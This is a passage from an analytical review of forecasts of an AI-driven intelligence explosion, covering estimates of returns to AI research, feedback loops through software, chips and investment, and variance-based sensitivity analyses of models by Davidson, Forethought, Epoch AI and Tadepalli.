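But OpenAI's spending on compute grew even faster, at a rate of about 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year. To combine the two inputs, Ho and Whitfill need the elasticity of research effort to compute. They assume that markets are competitive, in which case this elasticity equals compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, and adding their shares in the company and other research costs, brings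 it to about 75 per cent. They use 0.67, the average of the two:

g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

Including compute lowers r from 1.3 to just below 1. By this calculation, compute supplied about three quarters of the growth in research effort, while the staff-only estimate attributed all of that growth to staff. Leaving out compute inflates r whenever compute grows faster than staff.

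An r of 0.96 applies when labour and compute both grow, but in the software loop only labour grows. If labour contributes one third of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 26 per cent. Progress then accelerates only if one third of r exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill note that this puts all their estimates below the threshold. Even the language-model estimate of 1.89 becomes 0.63, although the top of its interval is still just above 1, at 1.07. The factor of three depends on how well extra labour can substitute for compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate this from data on four AI companies.

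Compute's share of spending has little effect on r itself, which is 0.99 when the share is 59 per cent and 0.93 when it is 75 per cent. The share has a larger effect after the adjustment for fixed compute, which lowers these values to 0.40 and 0.23.

Other errors in counting effort would mean that the true r is higher than estimated. OpenAI benefits from research at universities and other companies, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than its own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a growth rate of only about 23 per cent a year for research and engineering staff across the whole sector. If effort grew at that rate, an annual tripling of efficiency implies an r above 5. That is probably too high, since ideas from outside the leading companies may be less useful if nobody has tested them at the largest scale. New recruits may also be less productive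 than existing staff, in which case effective research effort grew more slowly than headcount and r would be higher.

Deciding whose work to count is also difficult outside AI. Erdil and colleagues quote a study of research productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who wanted to include the falling price of artificial light. Bloom's team gave up because the price depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up all the relevant work.

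AI is a growing part of research effort. Leaving it out made little difference when it did little of the work, but as it does more, a calculation that counts only staff and compute for experiments will understate the growth of research effort and so overestimate r.

The next table shows the simple ratio for several measures of efficiency growth, using Ho and Whitfill's figures for research effort. The values do not include the further reduction for fixed compute.

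| Measure of efficiency | Gain each year | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-independent gains | 1.09-fold | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pretraining | 2.7-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Running cost at a fixed score | 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Whole process of building a model | Tenfold | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The choice of efficiency measure changes r by a factor of more than 20, far more than the choice between the two measures of effort does. The values are rough because the efficiency figures cover different periods, and two of them start in 2012, a decade before the staff figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines several efficiency measures into a central estimate of 1.07 for r, but that estimate depends on how much weight each measure gets.

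### Experiments that could improve the estimates

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of the same historical data will add little, and that researchers should run experiments. One proposal is to give researchers different compute budgets at random and compare how much they improve the software. This would test whether compute limits progress without assuming that a company's budget reveals how useful each input is. If λ is 1, a team with a tenth of the compute should progress at about a fifth of the normal rate if the elasticity of research effort to compute is 0.67, and at about two fifths if it is 0.4. A trial with enough teams could distinguish between these elasticities, but it would show only how people cope with less compute, and AI researchers might cope better or worse.

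They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, developers could make progress with small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would constrain them less. The retraining study by Gundlach and colleagues provides some evidence, since it compares the benefits of individual innovations at different scales. But it extrapolates to the largest scale, and a direct test at that scale would need as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

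A third proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data by varying the data and the algorithms separately. If most of it comes from data, Ho and Whitfill think a software-driven acceleration could be less likely. They add that it might still happen, because AI systems can improve data themselves by filtering it, checking it and writing new problems.

One commenter on the article at the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. The commenter suggested studying the real tasks that AI would have to take over and what prevents it from doing them now. Such a study would help establish when AI could supply most of the research labour, but it would not give a value for r, which measures how much progress a given amount of labour produces.

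AI companies could also improve the estimates by publishing data they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest gaps are in data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

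## What do feedbacks through chips and investment add?

The hardware and investment loops add new chips, which the software loop does not. With more chips, developers can run more AI researchers and more experiments. These loops could therefore make progress accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. But they are slower, and may be too slow to matter in the next few years.

### What each loop has to wait for

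Besides the software loop, Forethought distinguishes two feedbacks within the hardware loop: chip technology (better designs) and chip production (more chips).

A software improvement can take effect on every chip already installed, but a better chip design only affects chips made afterwards. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would change the world economy, accounts for this difference. It cites evidence that computing hardware loses about 30 per cent of its value a year through failure and obsolescence. Suppose new chips suddenly do twice as much calculation for the same price, and spending does not change. If developers buy only enough chips to replace old ones, half of the gain reaches the installed stock after 2.3 years. If the stock is already growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has been recently, most chips are new and half of the gain arrives within six months. The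 model's equations leave out the time engineers need to test a new design and get it into production.

Chip production has a longer delay. *GATE* cites estimates that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. AI might plan a factory faster, but builders still have to put it up and a few specialised suppliers have to deliver the equipment. The estimates are for construction by people, so they could be too long if capable robots did the work.

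These delays strongly affect how fast progress compounds. Suppose each turn of a loop produces 5 per cent more progress than the last. If a turn takes a month, progress per turn is 80 per cent higher after a year, but if it takes two years, progress per turn is only 13 per cent higher after five years.

The delay in the investment loop depends on what the money is spent on. A company can quickly rent chips that already exist, but this only moves them from one user to another. Once chip factories are fully booked, extra spending can't increase production until new factories are built.

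### How weak loops combine

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models an economy with several research sectors. Research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

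The feedbacks form a matrix, with a row for each sector that receives help and a column for each sector that gives it. Each entry is the receiving sector's returns to research, r, times the elasticity of its research effort to the helping sector's technology. An entry of 0.3 means that one doubling in the helping sector can sustain 0.3 doublings in the receiving sector. Diagonal entries show how much each sector helps itself.

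Growth explodes if the dominant eigenvalue of this matrix is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which each round of feedback multiplies progress across the whole network, once the balance between sectors has settled. With only one sector, it equals r times the elasticities along the loop, as before.

In this example, software has an own effect of 0.6 and chips have one of 0.5, so neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone. The table starts with one doubling in each sector and shows the doublings that each round makes possible in the next.

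| | Software, cross effects 0.3 | Chips, cross effects 0.3 | Software, cross effects 0.5 | Chips, cross effects 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Round 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Round 2 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Round 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.22 | 1.11 |

With cross effects of 0.3, the dominant eigenvalue is about 0.85 and progress dies away. With cross effects of 0.5, it is about 1.05 and each round is larger than the last. For two sectors with own effects a and d and cross effects b and c, the formula is:

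dominant eigenvalue = (a + d)/2 + √[((a − d)/2)² + b·c]

If a and d are both below 1, the eigenvalue exceeds 1 when b·c is greater than (1 − a)·(1 − d). Here the right side is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so two equal cross effects would each have to exceed about 0.45. Because the condition depends on the product of the cross effects, neither can be zero. If better chips help software a great deal but AI contributes nothing to chip research, the eigenvalue stays at 0.6.

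### Why a small share of chip research could matter

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and automates only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation starts from the full automation of software research, so it does not predict when that will happen.

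A rough calculation with figures from earlier sections shows how AI could matter even if it does only 5 per cent of chip research. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for software at OpenAI, counting both staff and compute, is 0.96. Jones's figures for Moore's Law imply an r of about 5 for chip density. The calculation assumes that AI labour is proportional to algorithmic efficiency times compute, and that when AI does 5 per cent of chip research, one per cent more AI labour raises chip research effort by 0.05 per cent. Each doubling of AI labour then sustains 5 × 0.05, or 0.25, doublings of chip technology.

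| Share of chip research done by AI | Dominant eigenvalue if experiments do not limit research | Dominant eigenvalue if compute for experiments supplies two thirds of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 2% | 1.06 | 0.54 |
| 5% | 1.21 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 1.46 | 1.11 |

In the middle column, software alone is just below the threshold, and AI doing 2 per cent of chip research is enough to cross it. In the right-hand column, better software supplies more AI researchers but no more compute for their experiments, so software's own effect is only 0.32. Better chips supply both, so the eigenvalue still exceeds 1 once AI does about 8 per cent of chip research. Leaving out chips therefore changes a forecast most when experiments are the bottleneck.

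The high r for chips drives these results, and chip density is an imperfect measure of the compute that a dollar buys. If r for chips were 2, AI would have to do about 21 per cent of chip research to reach the threshold in the right-hand column.

The eigenvalue also does not account for delays. In both columns software alone is below 1, so any acceleration requires the feedback through chips. If every improvement in chips took at least a year to reach researchers, there could be at most a Type I explosion, in which AI capability stays finite at every date. A model in which capability becomes infinite by a definite date must therefore either have a software loop that is strong enough alone or let some of the other feedbacks act without a minimum delay.

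### How GATE represents investment

*GATE* models a feedback loop between automation and investment. As AI takes over more tasks, output rises, and some of it goes into chips, hardware research and software research. These investments increase effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Developers use it to train more capable AI and run more copies, so AI can do still more tasks.

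The model's equation for hardware research has the same form as the law of motion for A:

(dH/dt)/H = θ · I^λ · H^(−φ)

H is the compute that a dollar of hardware provides, I is spending on hardware research, φ corresponds to β, and θ is a constant. Software has a matching equation. The input to research is money rather than human or AI labour, so AI speeds up research in this model mainly by making the economy richer. Hardware and software efficiency also each have a ceiling, and halfway to it, counted in doublings, efficiency grows at half the rate it otherwise would.

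An imaginary "social planner" divides output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how automation will proceed, so investment can rise before the extra output arrives, much as shareholders now pay for data centres in the hope of later revenue.

Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs more per chip. If x is the compute added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock, the cost per unit compared with the normal price is:

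[(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·a·x)

Here a and χ set how severe the shortages are, and Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With illustrative values of 3 for χ and one year for a, adding compute equal to the existing stock costs 2.3 times the normal price per unit. Adding twice as much costs 4.3 times the normal price per unit, so the total cost is 3.7 times as high. At around this rate of expansion, one per cent more spending buys only about half a per cent more compute. Since elasticities multiply along a loop, the shortage roughly halves the strength of the investment loop.

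Automation in the model depends on effective compute. Users choose how much training compute AI would need to do every task, and how far below that level automation begins to spread. If the gap is a factor of 10,000, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start, compared with another half if the gap is a factor of 100.

Users can also vary the returns to research, the limits on efficiency, the cost of rapid expansion, and the planner's patience and aversion to risk. They can test policies such as a tax on hardware or a cap on the size of training runs. One optional setting makes the planner undervalue research, as companies do when others share the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall before it is complete, which tends to reduce or delay investment.

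*GATE* holds productivity outside AI constant, so users can't let AI speed up technological progress in the rest of the economy. Epoch AI says that for many parameter values this feedback would make future consumption infinite, which the planner's calculation cannot easily handle. A run of *GATE* without an explosion is therefore little evidence against the result of Davidson and colleagues, whose model includes feedbacks between research sectors. Epoch AI acknowledges that this omission may make its results too conservative. The standard planner errs in the other direction because it invests as if whoever paid for research received all the benefits.

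### What the remaining human tasks do to the loops

In *GATE*, abundant work on one task cannot fully make up for scarce work on another. So even unlimited AI labour in the automated tasks raises the economy's total labour input only to a ceiling, which depends on the tasks that people still do. The table gives this ceiling for an illustrative elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Users can assume either that displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks or that they don't move at all, and the table covers both cases.

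| Share of tasks automated | Highest labour input if workers move | Highest labour input if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 times today's | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times |

Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. In the table, if workers can move, the ceiling quadruples whenever the share of tasks left to people halves. Halving that share at regular intervals would make the ceiling rise exponentially, but for growth to keep accelerating, the share has to shrink at an increasing rate or reach zero. The result therefore depends on a forecast of automation as well as on the strength of the feedbacks.

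Research might hit a limit even after every task is automated. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do them at the same time, and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. The article calls this implausible for the enormous numbers that automation would supply, but says automated research will probably still produce an explosion. This limit would lower the matrix's entries as research effort grew, so an eigenvalue that started above 1 might not stay above 1.

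### Are these loops too slow to matter soon?

There is a strong case for leaving feedbacks that run through the whole economy out of a short forecast. In the table above, automating 10 per cent of tasks raises labour input by at most 23 per cent, and output would rise by less because land and capital also limit it. The stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year, a pace that economic growth can't explain and could not sustain for long. New factories take about two years to build, so a feedback loop that depends on them can complete only two full turns in a five-year forecast. Cunningham and colleagues add that power, capital or economic growth may come to limit the supply of compute.

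(The ultimate physical limit is not a concern on this timescale. *GATE* caps usable compute at the level that one per cent of the solar energy reaching the Earth could support. This is equivalent to about 7 quadrillion Nvidia H100 chips.)

The investment loop can start before the economy grows, because AI companies already spend revenue on compute. Their revenue can become a larger share of an economy that is barely growing, and investors can advance the money before the revenue arrives. Cunningham and colleagues note that the proceeds can also pay for data collection, so this loop may relieve more than one bottleneck.

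This shows that an investment loop exists, but not that it will speed up progress beyond the trend. Past growth in compute already includes what companies bought with their revenue and their investors' money. A forecaster who extends that trend and then adds an investment loop counts the same purchases twice. The loop adds to the forecast only if better AI makes spending grow faster than it has in the past and the extra money buys more chips instead of raising their price.

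For the next two years, chips already on order and factories already under construction probably matter more than any new feedback through hardware. Leaving this feedback out of a forecast that covers five years or longer is much harder to justify, because even a small AI contribution to chip research can change the forecast's direction.

The investment loop can also slow progress. If AI products earn less than investors expect, companies will buy fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues observe that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, so software would probably improve more slowly too. The next products would then be less likely to win investors back.

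## Which uncertain parameters matter most in a formal sensitivity analysis?

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI finds that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency matters most to whether the software loop can sustain an acceleration. Learning this rate exactly would remove, on average, 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the answer. Earlier forecasts of how fast the change would be depend more on other inputs, such as the compute needed to train highly capable AI.

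### From single inputs to combinations

The simplest sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time. The forecaster sets every input to its best guess, moves one from the bottom of its range to the top, and records how much the forecast changes. This takes few runs and shows the direction of each effect. But because the other inputs stay at their best guesses, the test can't show that an input matters much more when another one is high.

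A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. It covers combinations of unusual values and shows how widely the forecasts spread, but not which inputs cause the spread.

Variance-based analysis uses the same kind of random draws but divides the variance of the result among the inputs. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index, the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned one input exactly. For an outcome Y and an input x:

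S = 1 − E[Var(Y | x)] / Var(Y)

Var(Y) is the variance with every input uncertain, and E[Var(Y | x)] is the average variance that remains once x is known. If Y is a yes-or-no outcome, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that give "yes".

Suppose an event happens only if two independent conditions both hold, and each has a 50 per cent chance. The event happens in a quarter of runs, so the variance of the outcome is 3/16. If the forecaster learns that one condition fails, no uncertainty remains. If that condition holds, the event has a 50 per cent chance and the variance is 1/4. The average variance across the two cases is 1/8, which is one third less than 3/16, so the condition's index is one third. The other condition has the same index, and the remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two conditions.

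A one-at-a-time test gives different results depending on its starting case. Each condition seems decisive if both hold at the start, but neither seems to matter if both fail, because changing one leaves the other failing.

Variance-based analysis works well for this example, but like the simpler methods, it can't detect wrong equations or the effect of an input the forecaster never varied.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

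In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could automate all of them. His simulation includes the software, hardware and investment loops. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he explains that he turned to sensitivity analysis because he knew of no simple formula for the answer once partly capable AI helps to build its successors.

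With every input at his best guess, the transition takes about 12 years if AI doesn't contribute to research or the economy, and about 5 years if it does. Davidson then varied each input from a "conservative" value, which makes the transition slower, to an "aggressive" one. He ranked the most important inputs as follows:

1. The compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
2. The gap between that requirement and the compute needed for AI that can do 20 per cent of them.
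3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, which λ represents in the law of motion.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate software and hardware research than the rest of the economy.
6. How strongly the remaining human tasks hold back research.
7. How far AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer.

The two most important parameters describe how difficult the target is. Feedback parameters come next, although the size of the gap also affects how much weaker AI can help along the way.

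The ranking also reflects how uncertain each input was. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation, but he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. An input with a range that wide can dominate the results even if a tenfold change in it has only a moderate effect. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces the model's website, calls the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

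Davidson also did a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 runs. He correlated some of the inputs so that, for example, runs with fast growth in spending on software research usually also had fast growth in spending on hardware research. He redrew any combination implying that AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of AI research. Redrawing these combinations lowered the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold, which is one reason the median transition took 3 years in the simulation, compared with 5 years in the best-guess run.

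Davidson repeated the simulation with a lower training requirement.

| Median training requirement, with 2020 algorithms | Median year of full automation | Median length of transition | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 operations | 2043 | 2.9 years | 0.8–12.5 years |
| 10^31 operations | 2034 | 1.7 years | 0.5–6.1 years |

The lower requirement brings full automation forward by almost ten years and shortens the median transition by just over one.

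A gap size that is "aggressive" for the speed of the transition can be "conservative" for the date of full automation. If the requirement for full automation is held fixed, a narrow gap means that AI becomes useful only shortly before it can do everything. The transition is then fast, but full automation comes later because AI has given less help beforehand. A wider gap makes the transition slower and full automation earlier.

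Some of the inputs now look out of date. Davidson assumed that software efficiency for training AI doubled only every two and a half years, while the best-known estimate for language models is about every eight months. He noted at the time that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

The simulation also didn't capture all of his uncertainty. After allowing for sudden jumps in capability and delays in putting AI to use, he widened the 10th–90th percentile range from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years.

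### How much progress could fit into one year?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from a later point, when AI can do all AI research. In its scenario, an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons.

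Three uncertain inputs largely determine the results. One is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over the research. Forethought gives it a range of 2 to 32 and a median of 8. Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model suggested 10 to 28, but Forethought chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

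The second input, r, ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Forethought starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and raises it to 4 to include greater capability and improvements made after the main training stage. It then lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware stays fixed, and to 1.2 because ideas will have become harder to find by the time AI takes over. Each step involves judgement, so Forethought deliberately uses a wide range.

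The remaining input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought estimates that training efficiency could rise by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. Forethought made this estimate by comparing AI training with human learning, then guessing how far better data and learning methods could surpass the brain. It calls this input a massive remaining uncertainty.

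In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress begins to slow. The simulation also samples a fourth, less important input, which describes how much a sudden doubling of research labour speeds up progress.

The results are the chances of compressing several years of progress into a short period:

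| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

These years count progress from compute and software together. Forethought assumes that software supplied half of recent progress, so with compute fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. Forethought advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

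The Monte Carlo results don't show which input matters most, so the next table varies one input at a time in Forethought's published equations and holds the others at their medians. One year of progress counts as eight doublings of software, since Forethought also assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. The last three columns show roughly how much progress happens in the fastest year.

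| Input | Low, median and high values | Progress at low value | At median | At high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2, 8, 32 | 1.3 years | 4.4 years | 6.7 years |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4, 1.2, 3.6 | 1.0 years | 4.4 years | 11 years |
| Distance to limits | 6, 11, 16 years | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Effect of doubling research labour (doublings of pace) | 0.15, 0.3, 0.6 | 4.3 years | 4.4 years | 4.5 years |

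r has the largest effect, followed by the initial speed-up. The distance to the limits seems to matter little, because at the median r progress slows long before software gets there. But if r is 3.6, software gets almost all the way to its limit within the year. Changing the distance from 6 to 16 years then changes the amount of progress from 6 years to 16. The one-at-a-time test misses this because it never combines a high r with a distant limit, which is how most runs with ten years of progress in one year would come about.

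The results also depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters. In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over completely. Because this version starts earlier, Forethought raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limits further away. The chance of compressing at least three years of progress into one hardly changed, at 59 per cent, but the chance of compressing at least ten years rose to 32 per cent. Forethought thinks the higher input values probably caused this increase.

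### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

Davidson and Forethought show how widely forecasts can vary, but neither calculates how much of the variance comes from each input. Tadepalli does this for the narrower question of whether the growth rate of AI technology will eventually keep rising if compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

Tadepalli objects to the standard model, in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Taken literally, this means some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a leading scientist. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks that cannot easily replace each other. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest.

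AI progress helps research in two ways. It increases capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

Whether progress accelerates in the long run depends on whichever improves more slowly, AI's efficiency or its capability. If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but the tasks left to people limit progress. If capability improves quickly but efficiency doesn't, AI can do almost every task, but the same stock of compute has to cover all of them, so the supply of AI labour never grows.

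Tadepalli calculates a return for each. The return on efficiency is the familiar ratio of two growth rates:

r_E = g_E / g_R

Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research labour. With Tadepalli's baseline values of 0.92 and 0.86, r_E is 1.07.

The return on capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of research tasks, let alone a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, in this case 50 per cent. As the time horizon grows, AI can do longer tasks and less work remains for people:

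r_C = (k · s · g_H) / [(1 − σ) · g_R]

g_H is the growth rate of the time horizon, and s is the share of this growth that comes from software. The number k describes how much research work consists of long tasks. At the baseline of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. A higher σ means that abundant work on some tasks can more easily make up for scarce work on others.

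Progress accelerates in the long run only if r_E and r_C are both above 1. At the baseline, r_E is just above 1 and r_C is about 3.5. To get r_C, we divide the rate at which the share of work left to people shrinks, 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 or about 1.16 a year, by 0.39 × 0.86.

The table lists the six inputs. The first three are continuous growth rates, followed by the yearly multiples they imply.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
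|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, g_E | 0.92 (2.5-fold) | 0.42–2.02 (1.5-fold to 7.5-fold) |
| Growth of research labour, g_R | 0.86 (2.4-fold) | 0.64–1.15 (1.9-fold to 3.2-fold) |
| Growth of time horizon, g_H | 1.93 (6.9-fold) | 1.57–2.36 (4.8-fold to 10.6-fold) |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Task-length index, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

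### What the 200,000 draws show

Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs, sampling each input independently. Efficiency improves fast enough to meet its condition in 56 per cent of the draws, capability does in 85 per cent, and both do in 49 per cent. Only capability improves fast enough in 37 per cent, only efficiency does in 7 per cent, and neither does in 7 per cent.

The best-guess calculation is somewhat misleading about capability. The capability return, r_C, is about 3.5 at the baseline, but its median across the draws is 2.0, because the baseline values of k and σ are well above the middle of their ranges. The 95 per cent intervals for both returns include 1, running from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

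Growth in efficiency matters most. Its first-order Sobol index is 0.45, which means that learning its value alone would remove 45 per cent of the variance on average. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. Of those five, growth in research labour has the highest index, at 0.11, and none of the rest exceeds 0.02. Both conditions are met in 85 per cent of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

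The six single-input indices add up to only about 0.61. The remaining two fifths of the variance come from combinations of inputs, and the published figures are enough to divide this part further:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency alone | 45% |
| The other five inputs, each alone | 16% |
| Combinations among the other five | 8% |
| Combinations of efficiency growth with the others | 31% |

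Combinations of parameters matter because the outcome depends on crossing two thresholds. However fast research labour grows, r_E stays below 1 if efficiency grows very slowly and above 1 if it grows very fast. In between, the growth of research labour determines whether r_E exceeds 1. Varying one input around the baseline would also be misleading, because the baseline r_E is so close to 1 that a small change in either growth rate reverses the outcome.

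The table implies that efficiency growth contributes to 76 per cent of the variance, either alone or in combination with other inputs. Knowing the other five inputs exactly would still leave about three quarters of the original uncertainty.

An index of 0.45 still leaves a good deal of uncertainty. The outcome starts with a probability close to 50 per cent, which gives a variance of about 0.25. Learning the growth of efficiency would reduce this to about 0.14 on average, the variance of a forecast of 16 or 84 per cent. Learning the other five inputs instead would leave a variance of about 0.19, which corresponds to a forecast of about 25 or 75 per cent.

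An input can have a low index even if it is poorly measured. Tadepalli's baseline for k comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the same method gives 0.52 instead of 1.31 if it includes all tasks longer than one hour. Yet k has an index of 0.02, because the condition for capability usually holds whatever the value of k. Better data on long tasks could help other forecasts, but it would do little to reduce the uncertainty in this one.

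### Would other assumptions change the ranking?

Efficiency growth ranks first partly because Tadepalli gives it a wide range. The top of its range is almost five times the bottom, compared with less than twice for research labour. Both have the same proportional effect on r_E. Efficiency growth accounts for about 85 per cent of the variance in r_E and research labour for 15 per cent, according to a short calculation on the logarithmic scale, where the variances of the two inputs add.

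Tadepalli's range for research labour excludes the sector-wide growth of research staff, about 23 per cent a year. If the range started at that figure (a continuous rate of 0.21) instead of at 0.64, research labour would account for about 60 per cent of the variance in r_E and efficiency growth for about 40 per cent. The sector-wide figure is probably too low, but the ranking of the two parameters depends on whether the range includes it.

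The range for efficiency growth is debatable too. Tadepalli combines four estimates of between 0.09 and 1.17, giving half the weight to the one based on the cost of running AI. The width of the combined range reflects the average uncertainty within each estimate but ignores the disagreement between them, so the range starts at 0.42 even though one estimate is 0.09.

The choice of sources affects the result more than the method of combining them. If each draw took its efficiency growth from one of the four estimates at random, using the same weights, the condition for efficiency would hold in about 57 per cent of draws instead of 56. If Tadepalli had left out the estimate of 0.09, the condition would hold in about 70 per cent.

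The 49 per cent figure is the share of draws that produce a self-sustaining acceleration when parameters are drawn from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of such an acceleration, and writes that even if the model were exactly right, such noisy data from past AI development "cannot support a precise probability".

Tadepalli also assumes that the inputs are independent, on the grounds that they come from unrelated data sources. However, faster progress in algorithms would tend to raise both efficiency growth and software's share of time-horizon growth, so the two conditions would hold together more often than if the inputs were independent. The conditions hold in 56 and 85 per cent of draws, so both must hold in between 41 and 56 per cent, whatever the relationship between them. The overall share is therefore not very sensitive to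 the independence assumption, but correlation would make the Sobol indices harder to interpret, because the variance cannot be cleanly divided between inputs that move together.

Forethought's simulation has a similar problem. It draws r independently of the effect of doubling research labour, although r equals that effect divided by β. A draw in which extra labour is more useful therefore also implies that ideas get harder to find faster. Forethought defends this by arguing that the best evidence is about r itself, so a change in one part of the ratio should come with a change in the other. A forecaster with separate evidence about β would have to draw the inputs differently.

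The ranking would also change if the question were when acceleration might begin. Tadepalli's outcome is only whether the growth rate eventually keeps rising, and the growth of the time horizon has an index of 0.00. But it matters a great deal for dates, since the time horizon grows a hundredfold in about two years at the top of Tadepalli's range and in about three at the bottom. Similarly, doubling Forethought's initial speed-up makes the whole acceleration happen twice as fast but has no effect on whether r is above 1.

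A more robust result is that efficiency is more likely than capability to hold back an acceleration. In 80 per cent of Tadepalli's draws, r_E is lower than r_C. Research labour appears in the denominator of both and cancels out of the comparison, so the disagreement about how fast it has grown does not affect this figure.

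## How much depends on the form of the model rather than its parameters?

The form of a model can matter more than the value of any parameter in it. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of one model of AI research to the same data from four AI companies. In the first version, the software loop can sustain an acceleration if the returns to research, r, are above 1, but in the second it can't, even if r is 5. A sensitivity analysis of either version alone would not reveal this difference.

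### Can research labour replace compute?

AI research uses both labour and compute for experiments. If labour becomes abundant while compute stays scarce, researchers could design each experiment more carefully or run smaller ones. That might keep progress going, or good ideas might pile up untested.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is 2, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by 2 per cent when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu show that if AI can do all the research labour and compute stays fixed, the condition for a lasting acceleration depends on σ.

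| σ | Condition for a lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Equal to 1 | r times labour's share of research effort is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

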